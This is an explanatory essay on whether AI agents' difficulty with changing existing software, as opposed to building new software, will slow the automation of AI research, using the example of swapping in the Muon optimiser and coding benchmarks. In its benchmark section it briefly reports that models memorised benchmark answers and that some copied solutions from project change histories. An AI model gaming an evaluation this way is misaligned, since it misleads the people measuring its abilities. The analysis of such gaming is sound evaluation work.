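# Greenfield versus brownfield engineering as a bottleneck for automating AI research

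## What are greenfield and brownfield engineering, and why might they matter for AI research?

Greenfield engineering means building software where no earlier code constrains the design. Brownfield engineering means changing software that is already in use and must keep working. The terms come from construction, where a greenfield site is open land and a brownfield site has been built on or used before and may have bad soil. Richard Hopkins and Kevin Jenkins, two systems architects at IBM, applied "brownfield" to software in *Eating the IT Elephant* (IBM Press, 2008). The book attributes much of the delay and failure in large corporate computer projects to the systems already in place. Engineers plan as if those systems didn't exist, then find that a change in one place affects systems elsewhere. In a foreword, their colleague Chris Winter wrote from experience that more than 90 percent of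 new development went into a brownfield environment, and that a dollar's worth of new function cost four dollars by the time it was running there.

The distinction has since entered arguments about AI because AI companies are trying to use AI to automate AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides that research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing and debugging code), running them (often across many machines), and analysing the results. Much of this happens in the research stack, the software a lab uses to prepare data, train models, run experiments and evaluate results. An AI system that is excellent at building new programs but poor at working on existing ones might automate much of programming and still leave people to maintain the research stack.

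### Two examples and the ground between them

Greenfield engineering means building something new that nobody else depends on yet. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model changes its answer when someone rewords the question. No tool for this exists, so an engineer writes a short program that sends the questions, compares the answers and draws a chart. If the file format turns out to be awkward, the engineer can pick another without disrupting anyone else's work.

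The same engineer then makes a ten-line edit to a six-year-old program that loads training text, so that it drops duplicate documents. Forty people use the program every day, and another team's evaluation script relies on the documents arriving in a fixed order. The edit changes that order, and the script keeps running but now produces wrong scores. This is brownfield work, and the fixed order is a hidden constraint, meaning a condition that a change must respect even though nobody has recorded it in the code, the documentation or the tests.

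Most real jobs fall somewhere between greenfield and brownfield. An engineer who adds a new module to the old loader, say one that picks training examples by difficulty, can design the inside of the module freely but must make it work with the existing code. *Comprehension-Performance Gap In Genai-Assisted Brownfield Programming* describes brownfield tasks as maintaining and enhancing "legacy" code, meaning inherited code that an organisation still depends on. The code's age is only a rough guide to where a job falls, because some inherited code is small, tidy and well explained, and some code from last month is none of these.

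### Agents and the ways people measure them

An agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps with little human help. It usually works in a repository, which holds a software project's files and change history. A codebase is all the code an organisation works on and may span many repositories. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) calls a system brownfield once its repository no longer fully describes how it behaves, because part of that knowledge is in people's heads and in other teams' expectations. Osmani adds that some engineers now count a project as brownfield from the moment an agent contributes code that no person decided on line by line.

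Both agents and people submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository that others review before merging them into the shared code. Once merged, a change becomes part of the existing code that the next contributor works with. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* studies this process in an experiment with chains of two pull requests, where the same follow-up task builds on code from either an agent or a person.

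Automated tests are small programs that run the software on known inputs and check the outputs. Most coding benchmarks rely on them because they catch breakage quickly and take little effort to run. But passing the tests is easier than getting a change accepted. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had maintainers of software projects review agents' changes that had passed the tests, and found that the maintainers would not have merged many of them.

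METR also introduced the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then ran models on the same tasks. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. Those are hours of human work, and a model may need far fewer.

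Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective output of a researcher or engineer, while research acceleration is the factor by which it multiplies the overall pace of AI progress. Acceleration is lower than uplift when progress also depends on compute, the processing power used to run experiments. For example, under one set of assumptions considered by METR researcher Kwa (2026), an uplift of 2.83 yields an acceleration of 1.77.

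### The bottleneck argument

The brownfield gap is the amount by which an agent does worse at changing existing systems than at building new ones of equal difficulty for a person. The case that this gap will hold back the automation of AI research needs four premises:

1. Research at AI labs runs on software that is large, old or undocumented.
2. Agents are worse at changing such software than at building new software.
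3. Changing it is a necessary and sizeable part of AI research.
4. The weakness will not disappear as fast as agents' other limits do.

If all four hold, agents take over the parts of research that start from a blank file, while people still make or closely supervise changes to the research stack, which limits the pace of research. Researcher uplift then levels off below what agents' performance on new programs would suggest, and an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI capability driven by AI systems that do AI research, starts later or runs slower. The argument supports only a delay, because nothing in it implies that machines will never be able to do brownfield work.

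If the labs' software is mostly new and tidy, agents' difficulty with old systems still matters to banks and hospitals, but it slows the spread of AI through the economy more than the development of AI. If agents change old software as well as they write new software, the research stack may still require a great deal of labour, but the ordinary trend in time horizons already accounts for that labour, so forecasters don't need to adjust for it separately.

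The premise about brownfield work's place in research combines two claims, that there is a lot of it and that other work has to wait for it. Either could be true without the other. Even a small amount can delay everything else if an experiment cannot run until someone has changed the data loader. But researchers may avoid most delays, even when there is a lot of brownfield work, if they can build new tools beside the old ones. In that case, agents' weakness at brownfield work takes up engineers' time but doesn't limit the pace of a lab's research. If that weakness fades as quickly as agents' other limits, it means only that agents help less with research today than demonstrations on new programs suggest, which is of little use for forecasting the end of the decade.

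The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that compute for experiments would probably limit progress even with abundant AI labour. Where experiments are already waiting for processors, faster engineering speeds up research less, so a weakness in engineering matters less.

### The opposing view

One can equally argue that the gap is small, or that brownfield work is easier for agents. Existing code holds a great deal of information. It contains hundreds of examples of how the organisation does things, often comes with tests, and serves as a working specification, because an agent unsure what a function should return can run it and see. An agent starting a new project has a page or two of prose and must make every design choice itself. *ProjDevBench and the Greenfield Gap* (2026), a blog post on a February 2026 benchmark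 in which agents build entire projects from a specification, reports that they succeed "sometimes". Osmani would not let agents work unsupervised on an old codebase, but finds that they infer quite a lot of a system's structure from the code alone, and advises engineers to write down only what the code cannot show.

The brownfield gap is measured relative to people, who also find old code hard. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic's explanation is that fixing other people's bugs is slow and that humans struggle to keep so much unfamiliar material in their heads at once. If that is generally true, a long-lived codebase may handicap a person more than an agent, and the brownfield gap would be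 negative.

The case is good evidence that agents can do useful work across a lot of existing code. It is weaker evidence about deep changes, such as reworking the loader that forty people depend on. Four years spread over 800 fixes is little more than one working day each, and engineers could tell whether the repairs were working by counting the errors.

### Length, judgment and feedback

An agent can fail at a brownfield task for reasons unrelated to the existing code, most commonly because the task is long. An agent with a 27-hour time horizon would probably fail at a two-month greenfield project too. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario project, separates the length of a task from the code around it by defining successive milestones for AI coders. One milestone is to complete month-long projects that modify at most 10,000 lines, in files totalling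 up to 20,000 lines. The next also involves month-long projects with clear instructions and tests, but the changes exceed 20,000 lines and the files total more than 500,000. This isolates the effect of scale fairly well, but not quite the effect of brownfield work, since half a million lines can be new and carefully documented.

Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues, from two software projects of roughly one and one hundred person-years, that managing a large project takes more than the skills that suffice for short tasks. Part of the reason is that a long project becomes brownfield work even if it starts as greenfield. In month eleven, the engineers are changing code they wrote in months one to ten.

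How long a task takes also depends on who does it. The people METR timed for its original time horizons knew their field but not the particular codebase. Someone who has maintained the data loader for years may fix in twenty minutes a problem that would take a capable newcomer a day. An agent may therefore show a large brownfield gap when compared with the veteran, even if it shows none when compared with the newcomer. The comparison with veterans is usually more relevant to an AI lab because it already employs them.

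Research judgment, the ability to choose which problems and experiments are worth the effort, is separate from both greenfield and brownfield engineering skill. Anthropic finds that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. METR saw something similar in a test described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, although the task didn't involve working with existing code. Conversely, Claude has succeeded at a brownfield task that didn't require deciding what to research next. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, it traced the fault to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours. Lifland and Jurkovic likewise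 leave the choice of experiments out of their definition of a "superhuman coder".

Tasks also differ in feedback, the means by which an agent finds out whether its work is right. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) forecast that by the end of 2026 AI systems would have time horizons of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks whose results can be verified easily and with few resources. Such tasks also tend to split into pieces that need little context, which may explain some of AI systems' success on them. A comparison between a new compiler with a full set of tests and an old data pipeline with none is at least as much a comparison of feedback as of new and old code.

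Feedback is the hardest of these factors to separate from the brownfield gap, because a hidden constraint is one that no test checks. Researchers can make feedback more equal across a comparison by supplying thorough tests for every old system in it. But someone must discover the constraints before writing those tests, and doing so removes much of what made the system brownfield.

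## What makes an AI lab's research software hard for an agent to change?

The largest AI labs keep most of their research software private, so evidence about its size and condition comes from a few first-hand accounts and from open software that does similar work. The most detailed account is *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there for about a year and helped launch its coding agent, Codex. It describes one giant repository, mostly in Python, with no style guide that applied everywhere. The repository held both libraries by Google veterans and throwaway notebooks by new PhDs. Teams often solved the same problem separately, and French-Owen saw about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues. The automated checks on the main version of the code often broke, and tests could take about half an hour on GPUs.

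A lab's "legacy" code may be hard to change because it grew fast, and its age probably isn't the main cause. OpenAI grew from just over 1,000 employees to more than 3,000 during that year, and by the end French-Owen had been there longer than about 70% of the staff. The difficulty may come from having so many new people working on the code, rather than from the original programmers having retired, as may happen at a bank. ChatGPT was not yet three years old, but much of OpenAI's code was already organized around chat messages and conversations, and French-Owen warned that those structures were risky to ignore.

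This is one engineer's view from mid-2025, and it covers product code more than the research stack. Meta (2026) reports that its engineers tried agents on a data-processing pipeline of more than 4,100 files, in three languages and four repositories, and found that the agents "weren't making useful edits quickly enough". The engineers then documented more than 50 "non-obvious patterns" in the design. According to a passage that sysdesign-wiki quotes from Meta's post, adding a single data field meant changing six subsystems that had to stay in sync. This is close to a direct observation of hidden constraints hindering agents, but a company is more likely to write up a troublesome pipeline than an easy one.

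Open training frameworks are the best stand-ins for AI labs' private research software. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by a company that trains and hosts open models, gives line counts for four of them. Megatron-LM, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has 93,000 lines of core code and 269,000 lines in total. Microsoft's DeepSpeed has 94,000 core lines and 194,000 in total. Hugging Face rates both as hard for beginners. Its own framework, Nanotron, has 15,000 core lines, and TorchTitan, from the developers of the PyTorch machine-learning library, has 7,000. A lab's full research stack also includes PyTorch itself and software for running finished models, such as vLLM.

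Some companies build on these frameworks. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists Microsoft, Amazon and ByteDance among those that have adopted or adapted Megatron-LM, and Thinking Machines Lab built its internal library from a copy of TorchTitan. A lab's training code could therefore be sprawling or fairly compact. Open projects may be easier to work in than private ones. At AI Engineer's Code 2025 event, an audience member suggested that open-source projects survive partly because newcomers can find their way around them, while company software can survive in a poor state because it makes money.

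### Replacing an optimiser

Suppose a lab wants to reduce the computation needed to train its largest models, so it asks an agent to replace AdamW with Muon in the system that trains them. Both are optimisers, the parts of a training program that adjust a model's weights after each batch of data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, cites earlier work in which Muon performed about as well as AdamW with roughly half the training computation.

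AdamW adjusts each weight using only that weight's own gradients, which measure how the model's error changes as the weight moves. Muon handles a whole matrix of weights together. At each step *t* it adds the new gradient matrix *G* to a fading sum of earlier ones, *M*, and then moves the weights *W*:

*M*ₜ = *μM*ₜ₋₁ + *G*ₜ

*W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ − *η* · orth(*M*ₜ)

Here *μ* sets how quickly old gradients fade and *η* sets the step size. For a square matrix, orth(*M*) is the matrix nearest to *M* whose rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Muon approximates orth(*M*) with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

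Muon takes little code on one GPU. Large models don't fit on one GPU, so frameworks split the weights and gradients into pieces, called shards, and spread them over many. AdamW works with any split because it never combines one weight's gradients with another's, but Muon has to orthogonalise whole matrices. Take a matrix *M* with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Orthogonalising it gives roughly (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), which are at right angles. If each row sits on a different GPU and each GPU handles only its own row, it can only rescale that row to length one. The result is (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which are only 45 degrees apart. The program doesn't crash and the model still trains, but, as *MatrixFSDP* (2026) puts it, updating slices separately "is not the same algorithm".

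An agent may struggle to find the right file to change. It would naturally search for AdamW and open the file that defines it, but in a repository like the one French-Owen describes, it may find several versions, some of them unused. Even in a well-kept framework, the obvious file can be the wrong one. PyTorch's page of featured projects explains how developers added Muon to DeepSpeed. Muon needs gradients as matrices, but DeepSpeed flattens them into one long list of numbers before its ordinary optimisers run. The developers had to put the Muon update in an earlier function, where each gradient still has its original shape.

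They also changed the start-up code to mark which weights Muon should handle. Muon is for the matrices in a model's hidden layers, while AdamW still handles the other parameters, including the embeddings that turn words into numbers. An agent that selected weights by shape alone would wrongly assign the embeddings to Muon, because an embedding table is also a matrix.

An agent changing a lab's research software has to work out its hidden constraints. The hardest to get right are in the parallel layout, which is how the system divides work among GPUs. In Megatron's core library, each GPU's slice of the gradient storage must contain exactly the pieces of the matrices that its group of GPUs will update, according to *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026). An agent that reassigns matrices in the optimiser must therefore also change the gradient layout code, which is in a different part of the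 system.

An attention layer uses three matrices (query, key and value), which many frameworks store as one matrix for speed. NVIDIA's version of the Muon optimizer has a setting that splits them again, but it is off by default. The code runs with either setting, but orthogonalising the combined matrix gives a different update from orthogonalising the three separately.

Numerical precision is easier to overlook because its effects may appear much later. Lower precision makes the matrix multiplications faster but less exact. NVIDIA's *DTensor Tensor Parallel Accuracy Issue* warns that tiny differences can grow from one update to the next during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It traces several accuracy problems to how the system split matrices across GPUs. An agent could choose settings that work well in the first stage of training but cause trouble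 in a later stage that another team runs.

Checkpoints, the files that save a training run so it can resume, create further dependencies. AdamW stores two running averages for every weight and Muon stores one, so the new code can't simply resume an old run. Other programs also read these files. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSpeed bug in which people who only wanted to run a finished model couldn't load it without configuring an optimiser, which one developer called "extremely counter-intuitive". The choice of optimiser also affects later training. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), another model's technical report, cites evidence that a model first trained with Muon does best if its later training uses Muon too.

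Several of these conditions now appear in public documents, so an agent working with Muon can look them up. For an optimiser invented in-house, the agent would have to infer the equivalent rules from the code or ask the people who wrote it.

An agent editing the software can know all the constraints and still choose a design that fails at scale. INTELLECT-3 first had each GPU collect a share of the matrices, update them and send the results back. This worked in principle, but across many machines the overlapping transfers congested the network, so it switched to a different communication pattern. NVIDIA kept each layer whole on a single GPU and then had to support transfers of unequal size, because layers differ in size.

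The amount of code needed to fix a bug varies widely. Yu and colleagues studied 308 bugs that developers had fixed in the frameworks DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. One repair to DeepSpeed's attention code took about two weeks and 1,155 lines in two programming languages. A change to a basic data type in Colossal-AI took nearly five months and touched 37 files. But 48% of the fixes needed ten lines or fewer. For those, knowing which lines to change is harder than writing the code. Only nine of the 308 bugs came from Megatron-LM, so the study is weak evidence about that framework.

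**Testing without a full-scale run.** A full training run can occupy hundreds or thousands of GPUs for weeks, so the agent has to rely on small tests. The mistakes in this example mostly cause silent bugs, which are harder to notice than crashes because the program keeps running and only its results get worse. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts such bugs into nine categories and finds that eight have no general test of correctness, so someone has to work out the right answer in each case.

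Hugging Face ran into a bug in its training framework while training SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, on 384 GPUs. The framework split each weight matrix between two GPUs and set the starting values on both with the same random seed, so the two halves began with related values when they should have been independent. Small trial runs had used the same split, and their results looked sensible. The engineers noticed a problem only after about a trillion tokens (pieces of text), when the model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had done at the same stage. They found the bug within a day but had to restart the run. The reset and debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth as many as the main run.

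Better tests can catch some of these bugs quickly. Jiang and colleagues measured how long a known silent bug took to show up in a model's training error. The error differed from that of a correct run by 3% only after more than 4,000 steps, or six hours and 40 minutes. Their tool, TTrace, found the bug in 54 seconds by comparing the program's intermediate values with those of a trusted version on a single GPU. It also detected ten other known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library.

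An agent could use the same method for Muon by writing a simple single-GPU version and checking the distributed one against it. That would reveal the mistake with the two rows, but not network congestion, which appears only at scale, or a misunderstanding the agent had built into both versions, such as using Muon on the embeddings. Comparing the new training curve with AdamW's is less informative, because a new optimiser is supposed to change the curve.

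Code review can miss a silent bug because reviewers read the changed lines, and the bug can look normal there. The faulty line in SmolLM3's code set one random seed for the whole program, which is good practice in most software. The fix added each GPU's position to the seed. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to know how the framework split the matrices and why the halves needed different starting values. A reviewer from the optimiser team may also know nothing about the programs that read checkpoints. French-Owen says that OpenAI had no central architecture group, and that whichever team planned to do the work usually made the design decisions. Teams can move quickly this way, but there may be nobody who knows everything a change will affect.

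### How missed constraints compound

An agent that rarely misses any one constraint can still get most changes wrong. If a change involves *n* hidden constraints and the agent misses each one independently with probability *p*, the chance that it misses none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for some illustrative values of *n* and *p*.

| Chance of missing each constraint | 5 constraints | 10 constraints | 20 constraints |
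|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

An agent that satisfies 90% of constraints on average would complete a change with ten constraints only about a third of the time. To succeed half the time, it would have to miss no more than about 7% of constraints, and to succeed 90% of the time, no more than about 1%. Halving the miss rate from 10% to 5% would raise its success rate on a change with 20 constraints from 12% to 36%, so a modest gain in care or knowledge can look like a sudden jump in ability.

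Assuming that the agent misses each constraint independently is pessimistic. An agent that misunderstands how the system lays out its gradients will probably get several related constraints wrong at once, which concentrates the misses in fewer changes. If the agent missed either all ten constraints or none, a 10% miss rate would mean 90% success instead of 35%. The success rate for real changes is probably somewhere in between. If tests also catch half of the misses and the agent then fixes them, a 10% miss rate effectively becomes 5%.

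The same arithmetic applies to people, who wrote and overlooked the bugs in SmolLM3 and DeepSpeed. The brownfield gap therefore depends on how much more often an agent misses a constraint than the person it would replace. Someone who has maintained the system for years might miss 2% of the constraints, while a capable newcomer might miss 10%. On a change with ten constraints, the maintainer would have an 82% chance of satisfying them all, and the newcomer 35%.

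### Newcomers and maintainers

METR based its time horizons on people new to the code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports a small experiment on how much that choice matters. It used five recent issues (requests for a fix or improvement) from one of METR's own repositories, with one issue split in two. The repository's maintainers resolved them as part of their normal work. Outside contractors and three AI models then tried the same issues, and maintainers graded the results as they would a pull request.

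On the four tasks with times for both groups, the maintainers took 5, 20, 5 and 5 minutes, and the contractors took 81, 113, 69 and 93. The contractors were about 5 to 18 times slower, and their work on the 20-minute task still needed changes before it could be merged. The models succeeded less often than expected from the maintainers' times, but about as often as expected from the contractors' times. The simplest task for the maintainers, writing comments in ten files, took them under five minutes, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts.

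Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the repository's tools or statistical methods, while the models knew those but had trouble with the wider context of the code. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which are now far behind the best, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The gap between the two groups of people is more lasting evidence, but it comes from four tasks, and the contractor did one of them in a slightly different form.

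A lab that wants to compare an agent with its own engineers has to convert newcomers' hours into maintainers' hours. If maintainers are always 5 to 18 times faster, public models' 27-hour time horizon corresponds to about 1.5 to 5.5 hours of a maintainer's work. But the four results fit a fixed difference in time at least as well. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, and the extra time seems to be about 80 minutes spent learning the repository, whatever the task. If so, the conversion hardly matters for long tasks, and 27 hours for a newcomer is nearly 26 for a maintainer.

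The fixed time needed to learn a lab's codebase is surely much longer than 80 minutes. Kwa and colleagues note that new employees typically start to be useful after about a month, or 167 working hours. This is one reason they treat a one-month time horizon as a milestone. An AI system that reached it might be able to learn an organisation's context on the job, as a new employee does. A 27-hour horizon is about a sixth as long. An agent reads code far faster than a person, which should shorten the learning time, but it can't read what nobody wrote down. Unlike an employee, it also has to relearn the system for each task unless it or its users keep notes.

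Reviewing an agent's work also takes maintainers' time. In METR's experiment, they spent an average of three and a half minutes grading each attempt, so even a correct attempt saves very little time on a fix they could make themselves in five minutes. Agents are more useful to someone who doesn't know the code. Another participant in the AI Engineer discussion found Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, especially useful in an unfamiliar old repository with little documentation and an owner who was only sometimes available.

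### What existing code makes easier

The existing AdamW code also spares the agent many design choices, because it shows how the system registers an optimiser, reads its settings and saves its state. French-Owen thought Codex was "really good at working in a large codebase", but was not a neutral judge, having been on the team that launched it.

Code that has been in use for years also contains solutions to problems that its users ran into. "Starting fresh means rediscovering every problem yourself," warns Hugging Face, which experienced this while training SmolLM3. Nanotron, which Hugging Face had built from scratch, contained both the seed bug and a data loader that slowed down on long runs because its index grew with the planned number of training steps. The engineers' quickest fix was to copy in an older loader derived from Megatron-LM, which restored the speed but had a hidden constraint.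 It read each document's passages in order, so the engineers had to shuffle the data beforehand to keep one long, low-quality file from filling a whole batch and making the training error jump.

The change history may be the most useful resource. If someone added an optimiser two years ago, the record of that change lists every file they edited, and later fixes show what they missed. An agent can read all of this in minutes. Jiang and colleagues similarly used old versions of the code to recreate the 11 known bugs on which they tested their tool. When a change is supposed to make the program faster without altering its results, the agent can also test it by running the old and new versions on the same data and looking for differences.

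These advantages are greatest when a change resembles an earlier one. An agent adding another optimiser like AdamW can follow the existing code closely and will probably satisfy most of the constraints without knowing what they are. The same approach goes wrong with Muon, which needs the whole matrix to compute an update, because the surrounding code relies on being able to update each piece of a matrix separately. Research probably involves more changes like Muon than ordinary maintenance does, since a new method often breaks an assumption that every earlier method shared.

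## Do benchmarks show agents changing software less well than they build it?

So far, benchmarks don't show that agents are worse at changing software than at building it. In two studies that gave the same agents both kinds of task, most agents did better with existing code overall, but in one study the result reversed among tasks of similar size. Benchmarks do show that agents often write changes that pass a project's tests but that its maintainers would reject. The main benchmarks for new programs don't apply that standard, so it is hard to tell how much of this weakness comes from working in existing code.

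### Tests on existing code

A repository benchmark gives an agent a copy of a real software project from just before some past change, with a description of what the change should achieve. SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, draws on 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent gets the text of an issue that the project's developers have already resolved, and writes its own fix to the old code. A program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass after the fix. The rest already pass on the old code and should still pass, unless the agent has broken something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

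SWE-bench's checks for breakage make it a partial test of brownfield work. They cover only what the project's developers thought to check, so an agent can violate a hidden constraint and still pass.

SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of coding agents from 2024 until early 2026. To create it, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 that looked fair. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, many tests were unfair. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. Second, models had been trained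 on some of the answers, a problem known as contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory.

The flaws affect about 82 of the 500 tasks. If nobody could solve those without guessing or remembering the answer, the highest fair score would be about 84%, so the benchmark could measure almost no further improvement. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about large changes, because the tasks are mainly simple bug fixes in a few well-known repositories, according to the research group Epoch AI.

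OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that advice within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to Hyrax (2026), a company blog, Anthropic reported 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI then audited the tasks. An AI-assisted review flagged 27.4% of them as broken, and engineers who reviewed them separately put the figure at 34.1%. Some tests were too strict and others too weak, and some instructions were misleading or omitted requirements that the tests enforced.

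If about 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved every fair task and nothing else would score about 70%. The best models scored ten points more. Weak tests explain part of the difference, because they let incomplete fixes pass, and the engineers considered them the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Copying probably explains some of the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' change histories. Reading the history is good practice in real brownfield work, where it doesn't yet contain the change the agent is about to make.

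FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, comes closer to brownfield work because it grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source repositories spent more than 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, and the agent has to infer the rest from the code and the project's guidelines. Maintainers mark some grading criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed one, and any such change scores zero. Otherwise, a change's score depends on how many criteria it meets, including ones for style and readability. Tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others.

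In one task, the agent has to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each multi-line warning through the new function but printed the remaining lines directly. Users see the same text either way, but if a developer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of each would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker. Ordinary tests miss this kind of problem because nothing goes wrong until someone makes another change.

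Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October. Its tasks come from 55% more repositories, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. The table shows how eight models did on the old and new versions.

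| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 45% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 48% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 60% |

These scores slightly understate how often a maintainer would accept the work, because a change can clear every blocker and still lose points for style. Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

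The same two models led on the harder version, but the scores spread over about 28 points instead of 11. The top two lost a fifth of their score or less, while the bottom three lost more than half. This is some evidence that the difficulty with larger changes and unstated requirements fades as models improve, which would weaken the bottleneck argument. But Cognition made the tasks larger, stricter and more varied at once, so the scores don't show which of these changes hurt the weaker models.

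### Maintainers' reviews of changes that pass the tests

In METR's study, four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each change.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such judgments vary. METR therefore expressed the models' results as a percentage of the human rate, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' scores based on maintainers' decisions were, on average, 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

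Some of the rejected changes only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the original problem. These failures matter more for the bottleneck argument, since an agent can often correct its style after a reviewer points out the problem. METR gave the agents only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and it doesn't consider the result evidence of a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The maintainers also ignored whether a change included its own tests, which worked in the agents' favor.

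The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents would probably do better. It is uncertain whether maintainers' acceptance is improving as fast as test scores. Across all five models, acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is not evidence of a difference.

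METR's result is a reason to discount benchmark scores for work on existing code, but it doesn't measure the gap between how well agents change software and how well they build it. Measuring that gap would also require experienced engineers to judge whether they would want to maintain the new programs agents write, and agents' scores would probably fall by that standard too.

### Building from nothing

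Unlike in SWE-bench, the agent in NL2Repo-Bench starts with an empty folder and a requirements document, and has to write a complete Python library. Each of the 104 tasks is based on a real library, whose own tests grade the result. The agent has less freedom than most greenfield developers because those tests will run only if the new library works the way they require.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CODESPEC*, ran five agents on this benchmark. All used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but they had different scaffolds, the software that lets a model read files, run commands and keep track of its work. With Claude Code as the scaffold, the model passed 41.6% of the tests on average, but it passed every test for only five of the 104 libraries. It did much worse on larger libraries, passing 62.0% of the tests for those under 1,500 lines and 19.3% for those over 4,000.

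*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 programming projects from a platform for university courses, including a bookstore management system and a BASIC interpreter. Most were in C++. Tests determined 80% of the score, and an AI review of whether the program followed the rules determined the rest. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 scored highest, with 77.85 out of 100. Across all agents, 27% of submissions passed every test, but agents could submit each project several times, so this isn't the share of projects they completed.

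The agents' unfinished work shows what tends to go wrong without existing code to follow. In a system for selling train tickets, every agent built user accounts and train searches but left out seat management. In the bookstore, agents matched parts of words, so a search for "math" also returned "mathematics". In a program that ranked teams in a contest, they re-sorted all the teams after every update, which gave the right answers but was too slow. An existing ticket system would have contained a seat table, and an existing bookstore's code would have shown how its searches worked. The models in this study date from 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to current ability.

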